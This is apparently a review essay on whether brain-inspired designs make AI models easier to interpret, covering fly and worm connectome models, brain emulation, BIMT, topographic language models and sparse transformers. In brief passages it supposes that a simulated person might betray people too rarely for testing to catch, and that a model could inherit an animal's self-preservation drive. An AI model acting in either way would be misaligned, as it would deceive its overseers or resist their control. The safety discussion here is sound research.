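Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the strength of a synapse, and set it so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). That is impressive for a model that has no learning, hormones or electrical synapses and gives every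 neuron the same properties.

Neuromorphic chips can simulate a fly's brain much faster than a conventional simulator when few neurons are firing. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated one second of the fly's response to sugar. A conventional simulator took 4.4 seconds. Twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips took 0.054 seconds, or 0.012 seconds with coarser time steps, which is 80 to 350 times faster. Only 0.3% of the neurons fired in that test. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, the chips were only two to three times faster. These figures measure time, not energy use. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes another approach that needs little hardware, with a 166,700-neuron fly connectome on a single reprogrammable chip.

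Minnick and colleagues extended the model to the nerve cord, which controls the legs, and connected it to a simulated body. Their network has 172,433 units (including 6,404 cells, mostly glia, that aren't labelled as neurons), and they kept Shiu's parameters unchanged. They first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. For comparison, they scrambled the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners.

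Seven pathways worked in the measured wiring, failed in the scrambled version and met the criterion for the animal's behaviour. Sugar activated the feeding neuron and a bitter taste suppressed it, although the researchers had predicted that the suppression would fail. Results for some of the other pathways suggested that the simulation was missing some biology. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, fired when it should but couldn't drive the motor neuron it normally controls. In the animal, an electrical junction helps to connect the two cells, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added the equivalent of 208 synapses on each side, well over the roughly 160 calculated earlier, the motor neuron fired after every giant fibre spike.

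In the body, 20 simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in total. On average they reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for flies with scrambled wiring and about 7% for a random walk. When the researchers replayed a fly's own leg commands from a slightly rotated start, without sensory feedback, the fly reached 2%. So both the particular wiring and the feedback matter.

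The 95% is easy to overinterpret, because a formula written by the researchers, rather than the wiring, computes the turn towards the smell. The formula compares the odour on the left and right to supply the direction. The network supplies a number, called the valence, that determines how strongly the fly turns and whether it approaches or avoids the smell. Minnick and colleagues state this explicitly.

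The simulated fly's neural activity is also unrealistic. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odours for learning, respond to a given smell. In the model, 68% responded, and 67% kept firing without any odour once activated. This did little harm to navigation, but it disrupted learning. The simulated flies learned to avoid an odour paired with a punishment signal, but they learned the same avoidance when the punishment came without the odour. Learning became specific to the pairing only after the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the unmodified model therefore simulated odour-seeking fairly well but emulated it poorly.

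Training can hide such errors. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) embeds the fly's connectome in a controller for its whole body, but good walking alone is weak evidence of what the wiring contributes. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body still walked like a fly.

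### Is a faithful copy an explained one?

Even if researchers fixed every one of these errors, they would still have to explain how the simulated fly works, though it would be much more convenient to study than a real one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked how much the usual methods of neuroscience could explain. They studied the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated it running three video games, including Donkey Kong, and treated its transistors as if they were neurons.

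When Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a chip one at a time, some removals stopped only one game. Each of these transistors does a small, general-purpose job that one game happened to depend on in a way the others didn't, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors," as a neuroscientist might. Jonas and Kording found many real patterns in the chip's activity but did not recover how it processes information.

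A common reply is that neuroscientists lack data, whereas anyone who runs a simulation can record and change every cell. Jonas and Kording already had that access, because their chip was itself a simulation. Complete access makes experiments easier, but researchers still have to work out which ones to do. It also gives direct simulation no advantage over conventional networks, whose developers can read and alter every number inside them.

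Minnick and colleagues show that well-chosen experiments can identify what a part of the brain supplies, as well as whether it is necessary. They removed the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that contains the Kenyon cells. Flies in a small arena then reached none of three odour sources, although they still walked and avoided walls. When the researchers instead removed the same number of neurons at random, the flies reached 2.55 of the three on average, so the size of the damage didn't explain the failure. When they left the mushroom body out but set the valence by hand to roughly its normal value, the flies reached all three again, which identifies valence as the quantity the mushroom body supplies. This last experiment was partly bound to work, though, because the researchers' own steering formula uses valence as an input.

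Another of their experiments had the Donkey Kong problem. Removing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses stopped navigation, but it also nearly silenced the leg motor neurons, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the removed neurons had anything to do with finding a smell.

Recording all the activity on a neuromorphic chip can slow it down. Wang and colleagues found that counting spikes slowed Loihi 2 significantly, so they switched the counters off when they timed it. They therefore did not monitor individual neurons during their fastest runs.

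A simulated fly has one advantage over a language model, because biologists already know what many of its neurons do. They have spent decades activating and silencing particular fly neurons, and have learned, for instance, that one called DNa02 makes a walking fly turn. A researcher who finds DNa02 active in the simulation therefore has a good hypothesis before doing any experiment. Nobody has a comparable catalogue for the units of a newly trained network. But this advantage depends on the earlier biology, and would be much smaller for a copy of a poorly understood brain.

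### From flies to people

For AI safety, the relevant copy is a human one, and Mineault and colleagues evaluate a biophysically detailed version. It represents ion channels and the branching shapes of cells, whereas the fly models use simple leaky units. They consider it perhaps the most direct path to a human-like AI. It might fail in human-like ways, and people could apply their existing moral frameworks to it. But they say the difficulties have made it unappealing in the short term (within about seven years).

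One difficulty with simulating a human brain is the cost of mapping its connections. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from estimates for the mouse that a human connectome would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion by electron microscopy. They hope that a newer method could produce one for under $1 billion within ten years. It would give each neuron a molecular barcode that a light microscope could read, so that software could match up the fragments of a cell without human proofreaders. Nearly all of the saving depends on removing the proofreading, which nobody has shown the method can do at that scale.

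The amount of computation depends on how much detail a brain simulation needs, which is also unknown. Researchers have already run networks of simple units at roughly human scale. Detailed cell models need far more computation, about 500 processor-core hours to simulate one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 cells. If computation rose in proportion to the number of cells, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take around 860 million core-hours per second of activity. Mineault and colleagues mention methods that might make such simulations a hundred times faster, which would still leave 8.6 million core-hours.

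They also note that a human connectome wouldn't usually include the strengths of synapses, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond), or the rules by which synapses change with experience. Without those rules, a simulated person might hold a conversation but could never learn from it. They advise starting with the smallest possible animal, collecting every kind of data about it, and finding out which kinds a model can do without. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation will take a few decades.

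It's also unclear how anyone would recognise a successful simulation. Small errors grow quickly in a brain, as they do in the weather, so even an excellent model would soon diverge from the individual it copied. Mineault and colleagues suggest judging the model's long-run behaviour, more as one would judge a climate model. In an embodied Turing test, a judge would ask whether a virtual beaver behaves as beavers generally do, including in places where it wasn't trained. That seems sensible for a beaver, but with a powerful simulated person it could miss the main danger, because a betrayal might be too rare to appear in any sample of ordinary behaviour.

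Successfully emulating a human brain would carry its own risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated human would be mostly aligned, but argues that this person could think very fast and modify their own mind, and would hold extraordinary power while cut off from the rest of humanity.

Borrowing a principle avoids much of this. Temporal-difference learning takes a few lines of code and is easy to ablate. It doesn't bring in human favouritism, cruelty or kindness, whereas a full copy would bring in all three. Removing the cruelty from that copy would require the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary. Mineault and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools might one day steer a detailed brain model, but they call the idea speculative.

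Simulating a nervous system is more useful for learning about brains than borrowing a principle from one. When a borrowed principle fails in a machine, we learn little about the brain, because so much else is different. When the simulated giant fibre failed to drive its motor neuron, the researchers could trace the fault to a missing electrical junction. Scrambling the simulated wiring also shows which behaviours depend on the exact connections, and therefore what might be worth borrowing. Engineers have already built small controllers around wiring patterns from the worm. For the foreseeable future, direct simulation looks more promising as a source of principles than as a way to build a safe agent.

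### A middle route

Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, want something between borrowing a principle and simulating a nervous system. The models they call neurocybernetic behave as an animal does when connected to a body and an environment. Their internal parts should correspond to identifiable biological ones, such as brain regions or cell types, but they needn't include every neuron. They also treat the brain as a controller with objectives, an idea the paper takes from Wiener and other early cyberneticists. Researchers try to infer those objectives from recordings and behaviour.

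The main requirement is that people can understand the model. Park and colleagues give the example of a small decision-making circuit with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. A researcher can use the model to predict how weakening the inhibition would change the way the circuit weighs evidence, then test the prediction in an animal. A failed prediction shows where the proposed mechanism is wrong. A large black-box network might predict the same decisions more accurately, but Park and colleagues would use it to help train the simpler model, which would still provide the explanation.

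This is attractive for alignment because it makes the system's objective an explicit part of the model, which a connectome does not. But recovering an objective from behaviour is hard, because different objectives can produce the same actions. An animal that always returns to its nest at dusk might be avoiding predators, keeping warm or guarding food. Only an experiment that separates these, such as observing the animal on a warm evening with no food in the nest, would tell them apart. Park and colleagues hope to narrow the possibilities by combining recordings, perturbations and anatomy from many animals, and they cite early work that recovered control objectives from partial observations.

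Park and colleagues' paper is a research agenda, so nobody can yet compare such a model with Minnick's fly on accuracy or cost. The model would probably lose some fidelity, since its builders choose what to leave out. It could also inherit an animal's motives, including self-preservation, because Park and colleagues assume that an animal's objectives ultimately serve its survival.

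## Can small networks wired like a worm's nervous system be explained?

Neural circuit policies are small controllers modelled on the worm's wiring (a policy turns an agent's observations into actions). They are the best-known attempt to make a machine explainable by giving it the layout of a nervous system. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Ramin Hasani, one of their designers, said his team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, which he considered impossible for larger deep networks.

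The first versions copied a specific circuit from the worm. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) describes how researchers took the circuit that makes a worm move forwards or backwards when touched, kept its connections, and trained only its settings to control robots. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, 2018) reported that such networks performed as well as deep networks and that their dynamics could be interpreted cell by cell. By 2020 the designers had dropped that circuit but kept the general layout of the worm's nervous system.

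### Four layers and a changing speed

A neural circuit policy has four layers. Sensory neurons receive the input and pass it to interneurons, which pass it to command neurons. The command neurons also connect to one another, so they can carry information from one moment to the next. They drive the motor neurons, whose output is the action.

Each neuron in these networks has only a few of its possible connections. In the pendulum-balancing version described in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), each of the 3 sensory neurons connects to 4 of the 10 interneurons, each interneuron connects to 3 of the 4 command neurons, and the single motor neuron takes input from 3 command neurons. These settings specify only the number of synapses, while a connectome also records which neurons they join, so "worm-like"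 here means layered and sparse. The worm itself lacks close to 90% of its possible connections, according to *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021).

The units are unusual too. Their equation is

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

where x is the unit's state, τ is its time constant when there is no input, and A is the level towards which input pulls it. The quantity f depends on the unit's inputs and on the current state of the network. Because f appears in the first bracket, a stronger input also makes the unit respond faster.

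Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. If a weak input holds f at 0.25, x settles at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and its time constant (the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance to that value) is 1/1.25 = 0.8 seconds. If a strong input holds f at 9, x settles at 0.9 and the time constant falls to 0.1 seconds. Engineers call a network of this kind a liquid time-constant network because the time constant changes with the input.

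The idea comes from chemical synapses, which open channels in the receiving cell. The more channels are open, the faster the cell's voltage changes. An electrical synapse has a fixed conductance, and *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network built only from electrical synapses amounts to an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network, whose units respond at a fixed speed. Despite their biological origins, neither kind of unit spikes, because x changes smoothly and there is no threshold.

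### The lane-keeping experiment

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) used the design to steer a car. A convolutional network reduced each camera image to 32 features, and 19 liquid neurons turned those features into a steering command through 253 synapses. Giving every neuron input from all 32 features and all 19 neurons would have required 19 × 51 = 969 synapses, so the network had about a quarter of the possible connections.

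The alternatives included a purely convolutional network, a recurrent network of 64 fixed-speed units, and a 64-cell LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a built-in memory. Yuan (2020) reported on the technology site Synced that the worm-inspired network, including its convolutional front end, was 63 times smaller than the purely convolutional one. Its control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's.

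All the networks learned to imitate a human driver. The LSTM predicted the driver's steering best on recorded journeys, but it didn't drive properly on a test track when the researchers disturbed its camera images. Lechner and colleagues report that their network was more robust. Testing controllers only on recordings can mislead, because a small steering error there has no effect on the next image.

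To interpret the network, the researchers plotted each neuron's activity on a map of the route, showing, for example, which neurons became active in left-hand bends. They mapped each neuron's time constant in the same way and plotted the neuron's activity against the steering command. For the front end, they mapped the pixels that most influenced the output. Hasani told AIhub that these pixels lay along the kerb and the horizon.

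A person can inspect the activity plots of all nineteen neurons, which is an advantage over a network with thousands. But the plots alone don't show whether a neuron that becomes active in left-hand bends causes the turn, records it, or responds to something else in the bend.

### Drones and larger liquid networks

Researchers then tried liquid networks on drones, in a 2021 study led by Charles Vorbach and a 2023 study led by Makram Chahine. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) credits liquid networks with better flight navigation in conditions unlike those of their training, and also describes them as interpretable. The flights are evidence of robustness but not of interpretability, because a drone can navigate unfamiliar surroundings without anyone knowing what its neurons do.

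Liquid units are slow to compute because a program normally has to solve their equation in many small steps. Closed-form continuous-time networks instead use a formula that approximates the result directly. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) traces this work up to the LFM2 models, which are inspired by liquid networks and have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. The largest has over four million times as many parameters as a 19-neuron driving network, so we can't assume that its every cell can be read too.

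### Few neurons, sparse wiring or worm-like wiring?

The original network was small, sparse, laid out roughly like a worm's nervous system, and built from liquid units. Any of these features might have made it readable. Farsang and colleagues separated some of them by training five networks to keep a simulated car in its lane. Their main measure of interpretability was the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the curve of the road, averaged over all the neurons. They also counted how often the car left the road in 125 runs per season. The table gives the crash rates under the strongest noise they tested.

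| Units and wiring | Neurons | Trainable parameters | Correlation with road, summer / winter | Crashes, summer / winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, worm-like | 19 | 1,833 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
| Liquid, all-to-all | 19 | 6,365 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| Fixed-speed, worm-like | 19 | 482 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| Fixed-speed, worm-like | 64 | 1,828 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
| Fixed-speed, all-to-all | 64 | 8,320 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

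With half as much noise, the first four networks never crashed. The last crashed in 9% of summer runs and 6% of winter runs.

Worm-like wiring made no clear difference to the correlation for the liquid units. For the fixed-speed units, the 64-neuron network with worm-like wiring scored well above the one with all-to-all wiring. The smaller of the two fixed-speed networks with worm-like wiring had the higher correlation, making it more readable, but it crashed more often than the larger one.

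The table lacks a 19-neuron network of fixed-speed units with all-to-all wiring. Farsang and Grosu (2026) included one in a similar driving test in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, which compared nine kinds of unit, all in 19-neuron networks with all-to-all wiring. The three kinds based on chemical synapses had correlations between 0.65 and 0.77, while the other six, including the fixed-speed units and the LSTM, had correlations between 0.32 and 0.53. Having few neurons is therefore not enough to produce a high correlation. Fixed-speed units with worm-like wiring reached about 0.65 in the earlier study, which suggests that the wiring helps them even at this size, although the two studies used different training settings.

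Farsang and Grosu also added neurons to the simpler networks to match the parameter count of their most complex model. To their surprise, this made the simpler networks harder to interpret. They suggest that a network with few neurons has to learn a more meaningful feature in each one.

None of these experiments separates the effect of sparse wiring from that of worm-like wiring, because every sparse network also had the four layers. One test would be to keep the 19 neurons and the number of synapses but choose at random which neurons connect, much as Minnick and colleagues scrambled the fly's connectome. If the scrambled network were just as readable, the resemblance to a worm would be irrelevant to readability.

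The correlation is a weak measure of interpretability. If all 19 neurons duplicated the steering command, the network would score nearly perfectly, but an auditor would learn nothing about why the car turned. A network in which one neuron tracked speed and another tracked distance from the kerb would score lower and be much more informative.

### Turning neurons into rules

Wang and colleagues used a more demanding method. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activity from facts about the world, such as the car's speed, its heading and its distance from the centre of the lane. Each path through the tree is a rule a person can read, such as "the car is right of centre and pointing left". They compared six kinds of network on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, and driving. Within each task, they interpreted layers of the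 same size.

One measure, the mutual information gap, is large when a single neuron carries much more information about a rule than any other neuron. Neural circuit policies had the largest gap on all three tasks. In the running task they averaged 3.9 rules per neuron, against at least 5.6 for every other network. Their advantage was less consistent in driving, where a GRU, another standard recurrent network, had slightly fewer and shorter rules.

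The closed-form networks in this study had liquid-style dynamics but not the four-layer wiring. In driving, they ranked last on five of the six measures of interpretability and second to last on the other. This result counts against the claim in *Liquid Neural Networks* (2025), a telecommunications paper, that liquid networks in general are more interpretable. The paper cites decision-tree analysis as support, but in Wang's comparison the networks with worm-like wiring had the advantage. Farsang's liquid units did stay readable with all-to-all wiring, but this was judged by the weaker measure.

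The rules themselves were only moderately accurate. When the researchers worked backwards from a neuron's activity in the neural circuit policy to a rule, about 60% of the rule's conditions were true of the car at that moment. For the GRU, the figure was about 62%. An auditor who relied on these rules would often be wrong about the car's situation.

Removing neurons gave better evidence. The driving network had eight command neurons, and Wang and colleagues suspected from the rules that three of them hardly mattered. Two mainly followed the car's speed, and the third matched no rule. After they removed any one of these three, the car still covered at least 97% of the track without crashing. Removing any one of the other five cut this to between 3% and 29%. The rules had let them correctly predict which neurons were dispensable, as a good explanation should. Confirming what the other five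 contribute would require changing their activity and checking that the steering changes as their rules imply.

One neuron in the running task might work as an alarm, since it was most active when the cheetah was about to trip or flip forwards. After the flip signal, the reward for forward movement fell from 7.1 at the next step to 5.0 three steps later, because the flip threw the body forwards and left it badly placed to continue. Without the signal, the reward rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Engineers could monitor this neuron and intervene before a fall, even if they understood little else about the network.

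The researchers also showed ten people camera images along with the rules for the network's current activity, and asked them to guess which of two steering angles, one left and one right, the network would choose. They were right 65% of the time with rules from neural circuit policies and 60% with rules from other networks. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody guessed from the image alone, and a picture of a bend already gives a good hint, so it isn't clear that the rules helped at all. Although participants guessed wrong 35% of the time with the neural circuit policies' rules, they marked those rules as unhelpful only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for the other networks' rules.

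Wang's team also applied the method to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, trained on the same running task. The transformer scored about as well as the neural circuit policy on two of the three measures of how cleanly neurons divide up the work. But the team had to interpret 128 neurons, which produced too many rules for a person to follow easily. This is probably the strongest evidence that much of the practical benefit comes from having few neurons, which is also the least encouraging explanation for anyone who wants to interpret a large network.

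Each team that ran these tests included at least one designer of the 2020 network. The results may still be right, but independent groups have not yet produced comparable evidence.

### The unread front end

The 19 neurons receive image features from a much larger convolutional network, not the images themselves. Based on the layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list, the convolutional layers of their driving networks have about 104,000 parameters, compared with 1,833 in the 19-neuron controller that Farsang and colleagues tested.

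Researchers have examined the front end mainly through post hoc maps of influential pixels. In Farsang's five networks, which shared the same convolutional design, these maps showed that the front end relied on the road and its edges after training with worm-like controllers, but also used irrelevant parts of the image after training with all-to-all controllers. This held for both fixed-speed and liquid units. The influential pixels also shifted from the road surface in summer to its edges in winter. The maps show where these pixels are, but not what the 32 features in the original network represent or how the front end computes them.

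Wang's rules do not cover the convolutional front end. The simulator supplied the car's true position and heading, and the decision trees related those facts directly to the control neurons. If the front end mistook a shadow for the edge of the road and the car swerved, the control neurons might still have responded correctly for a car drifting off the road. An auditor could follow every step from the features to the steering wheel, but to find out why the shadow looked like an edge, the auditor would have to explain the convolutional layers, which are a conventional network.

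## Do modular, local or sparse connections make networks easier to interpret?

The experiments on worm-inspired controllers couldn't separate the effect of a worm-like layout from the effect of having few connections. Research on other networks comes closer. A network is sparse if most of its possible connections are missing, local if its units have positions and connect mainly to near neighbours, and modular if it divides into groups with many connections within them and few between them. Brains have all three properties to some degree, but an engineer can impose one without the others.

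### The locality argument

Seet and colleagues argue that local connections should make AI models easier to interpret because fewer features would interact at once. Nerve fibres are slower than the links between graphics processors and carry less information. The links between processors can handle the large volume of corrections that backpropagation sends between layers of a densely connected network, so engineers have had little reason to avoid models in which everything interacts with everything else. If their hardware had the brain's limits, they would have to build models with fewer simultaneous interactions.

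They support that last step with two older kinds of model. A generalised additive model makes a prediction by adding up a separate curve for each feature:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If y is the price of a house, f₁ might be the effect of its floor area and f₂ the effect of its age. A person can plot each function and read off how much that feature contributes to the price. But if a garden adds more to the price in a city than in a village, the model needs an extra term for the combination of garden and location. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 possible triples and more than a million combinations in all.

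The other comparison is with decision trees, which are readable because they test one feature at a time. Engineers often combine many trees to improve accuracy. The combined trees are harder to follow, but a program can still quickly calculate each feature's exact contribution to a prediction, whereas it can only approximate those contributions for a deep network. Combined trees also generally predict better than deep networks on data in tables, though not on images or language.

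These comparisons support locality less than they seem to. A path that tests ten features gives a prediction that depends on all ten jointly, so a tree can also contain high-order interactions. People can follow it because each step is simple and someone has already named the features. The inputs from a photograph are pixels, which have no such names.

Short connections don't rule out high-order interactions either. For example, each unit in a row could receive one input, a 0 or a 1, and a signal from its left-hand neighbour, then pass on whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Every connection is short, but the final output depends on all the inputs together, and changing any one reverses it. This row is also very easy to understand, which suggests that the number of interacting features is a poor measure of how easy a network is to interpret.

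Brains complicate the argument, because they have this kind of wiring and neuroscientists still struggle to explain them. Seet and colleagues concede that biological networks are hard to call interpretable in the sense used for machine learning. They attribute this mainly to neurons computing functions that don't match those of human mathematics, rather than to local wiring. But their own proposal calls for complicated units, since hardware that communicates less has to do more at each node to stay competitive. Local wiring might then only move the difficulty from the connections into the nodes. A single node can be very complex, as with the pyramidal neuron that took five to eight network layers to imitate.

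They propose designing nodes that use only functions people can understand, and penalizing the model for complicated interactions. They report no experiment on this, and most of the hardware they rate as expressive enough is still speculative. The exception, large-scale mechanical logic like Charles Babbage's engines, is far too slow to compete.

### Charging a network for its wiring

Software can impose a cost on long connections without any new hardware. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every unit of a conventional network a position in space and made training minimise

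loss = prediction error + λ × Σ(length × |weight|)

where the sum covers every connection and λ sets how much the wiring matters. They call the method Brain-Inspired Modular Training, or BIMT.

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, side by side at a distance of 1. Two hidden units, C and D, sit a distance of 1 above them, C over A and D over B. The output is higher up, midway between the two columns. If length is horizontal plus vertical distance, a vertical connection from an input to a hidden unit has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 2. Now suppose A connects to D with a weight of 3, B connects to C with a weight of 2, and the other two input-to-hidden weights are zero. Multiplying each connection's length by its weight and adding the results gives these crossed connections a total penalty of 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10.

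If C and D swap places and keep all their connections, the network still computes the same thing, but both connections are now straight and their total penalty is 3 + 2 = 5. The penalty on the connections to the output doesn't change, because the output is midway between the two. Periodically during training, BIMT checks for such swaps among the most strongly connected units, which gradual changes to the weights might never produce.

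The penalty also removes weak connections, starting with the long ones. Suppose λ is 0.01 and removing a connection of weight 0.1 would raise the prediction error by 0.0015. If the connection is straight, it adds 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the penalty, which is less than the error it prevents, so it is worth keeping. If it is diagonal, it adds 0.01 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.002, which is more than the error it prevents, so it is better removed. A standard method called L1 regularisation penalises the size of each weight but ignores the length of the connection, so it would treat straight and diagonal connections alike and give the crossed and uncrossed networks the same penalty.

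Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on small problems with known structure. A network trained to compute two formulas with different inputs split into two visibly separate parts. Another used only six hidden units to separate two crescents of points, and removing any one of its remaining weights caused mistakes. A third learned clock arithmetic with 59 numbers and formed three modules. Removing any one module cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so each module probably supplies something the others lack. Liu and colleagues liken the modules to voters in a majority vote, but three redundant voters could usually spare one.

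Accuracy dropped only slightly on most tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, or about a third more errors. In the three tests on formulas, the prediction error rose by factors of roughly 1.3, 8 and 11 but stayed low.

These experiments were very small. Each ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less, and one network was a transformer, but it had only two layers. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger problems. The structures were also sensitive to the starting weights. For clock arithmetic, random changes to those weights with a standard deviation of one millionth produced a noticeably different network. The general tree-like shape survived, but an engineer who retrained the network would have to work out the details again.

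### Does the distance matter?

BIMT combines L1 regularisation, which makes a network sparse, with a distance penalty and swapping. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested these components separately on MNIST. An automated method searched each trained network for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular ability. One circuit was supposed to detect circles and the other straight lines. The gap in the table is the difference between the circuit's output and the whole network's, so lower is better.

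| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Connections left in circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

Plain L1 accounts for about 86% of the full method's improvement on circles and 99% on lines. The brain-inspired additions do seem to make the circle circuit more compact, with about a third as many connections as L1 alone leaves. They barely affected the search time, which was about 2% shorter for full BIMT than for the unpenalised network. Swapping increased the memory needed for training by about half.

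Nainani trained one network of each kind and measured uncertainty by resampling the images. A slight change in the starting weights altered Liu's networks considerably, so the smaller differences in the table might disappear with retraining. It is also doubtful that the circle circuit detects circles. The search compared 8s with 3s and 6s with 5s, and in both pairs the digit with the closed loop has extra ink at the lower left, so the search could have selected a circuit that detects only that ink.

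### Language models with maps

Other researchers have copied the cortex's topography, in which neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. *Topoformer* (2025) describes this as one way in which the brain is more "naïvely interpretable" than a deep network, whose units are in no particular order. The paper uses local connections to arrange a language model's units in a similar way, and reports no significant loss of performance.

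Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed the 784 units of each layer of a language model on a 28 × 28 grid. They left the model fully connected and added a penalty to its training:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between how similarly two units behave and how close together they are, calculated over many pairs in small neighbourhoods. If the closest units behave most alike, r approaches 1 and the penalty approaches 0. If position is unrelated to behaviour, r is 0 and the penalty is one half.

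After training on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the model had clusters of units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, and clusters that responded more strongly to verbs or to nouns. Rathi and colleagues compared these clusters with brain recordings and found a similar pattern, though the match was imperfect. Clustering was moderate among the model's individual units and became strong once the researchers blurred the activity to imitate a brain scanner.

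The penalty that produced the map made the model modestly worse at predicting text. Its prediction loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for an otherwise identical model without the penalty. This is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 22 equally likely options instead of about 19. The model also did slightly worse on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, and about as well on other language tasks.

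*TopoNets* (2025) extends topography to several image networks and two small language models, one with 125 million parameters. At a comparable degree of clustering, its image networks performed substantially better than earlier topographic ones. This makes topography look more practical, but task scores and smooth maps don't show whether anyone can explain the network.

A map could help an investigator choose where to look, much as knowing what the fly neuron DNa02 does gives researchers a first hypothesis. But a cluster that responds to verbs may not cause the model to use verbs correctly, and its units may have other functions. Researchers could test whether topography helps by asking people to predict the effect of ablating a cluster, then comparing their accuracy with that of people making similar predictions about an ordinary model. The ordinary model should have its own map, made after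 training by placing similar units together, because making one does not reduce its performance.

Pathway's *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) is more ambitious, and presents a new architecture as the "missing link" between the transformer and models of the brain. The team members who conceived the architecture and worked on its theory also ran the experiments, including those on its artificial synapses, and programmed the baselines. That is normal for a new design, but a developer's choice of baseline can greatly affect the comparison. An outside group would need to retrain the model, compare it with a well-tuned transformer, and test its explanations by intervention before anyone relied on them.

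### Sparse transformers

The clearest circuits in language models so far have come from work that didn't set out to imitate a brain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. The units have no positions, so the method doesn't favor local connections. The researchers wanted to reduce superposition, and a unit with only a few connections is less able to mix unrelated features.

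Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well, holding every other unit at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a conventional model that predicted code equally well. When they instead ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed.

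The circuit that closes a quotation has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that fetches information from earlier in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation covers only some of what they do. Only some of these parts kept the same meaning across ordinary code.

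Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This suggests ways to make it fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model closes two brackets whenever opening brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens. It correctly closes a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens, or 20%. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the share falls to 5% and the model closes only one. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues tested both changes on their model, and both caused the predicted errors. The long list also caused errors in conventional models of similar ability.

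This is much better evidence than a tidy diagram, because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had yet observed. But it came from favourable cases, since the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. More complicated tasks still involved units with several functions.

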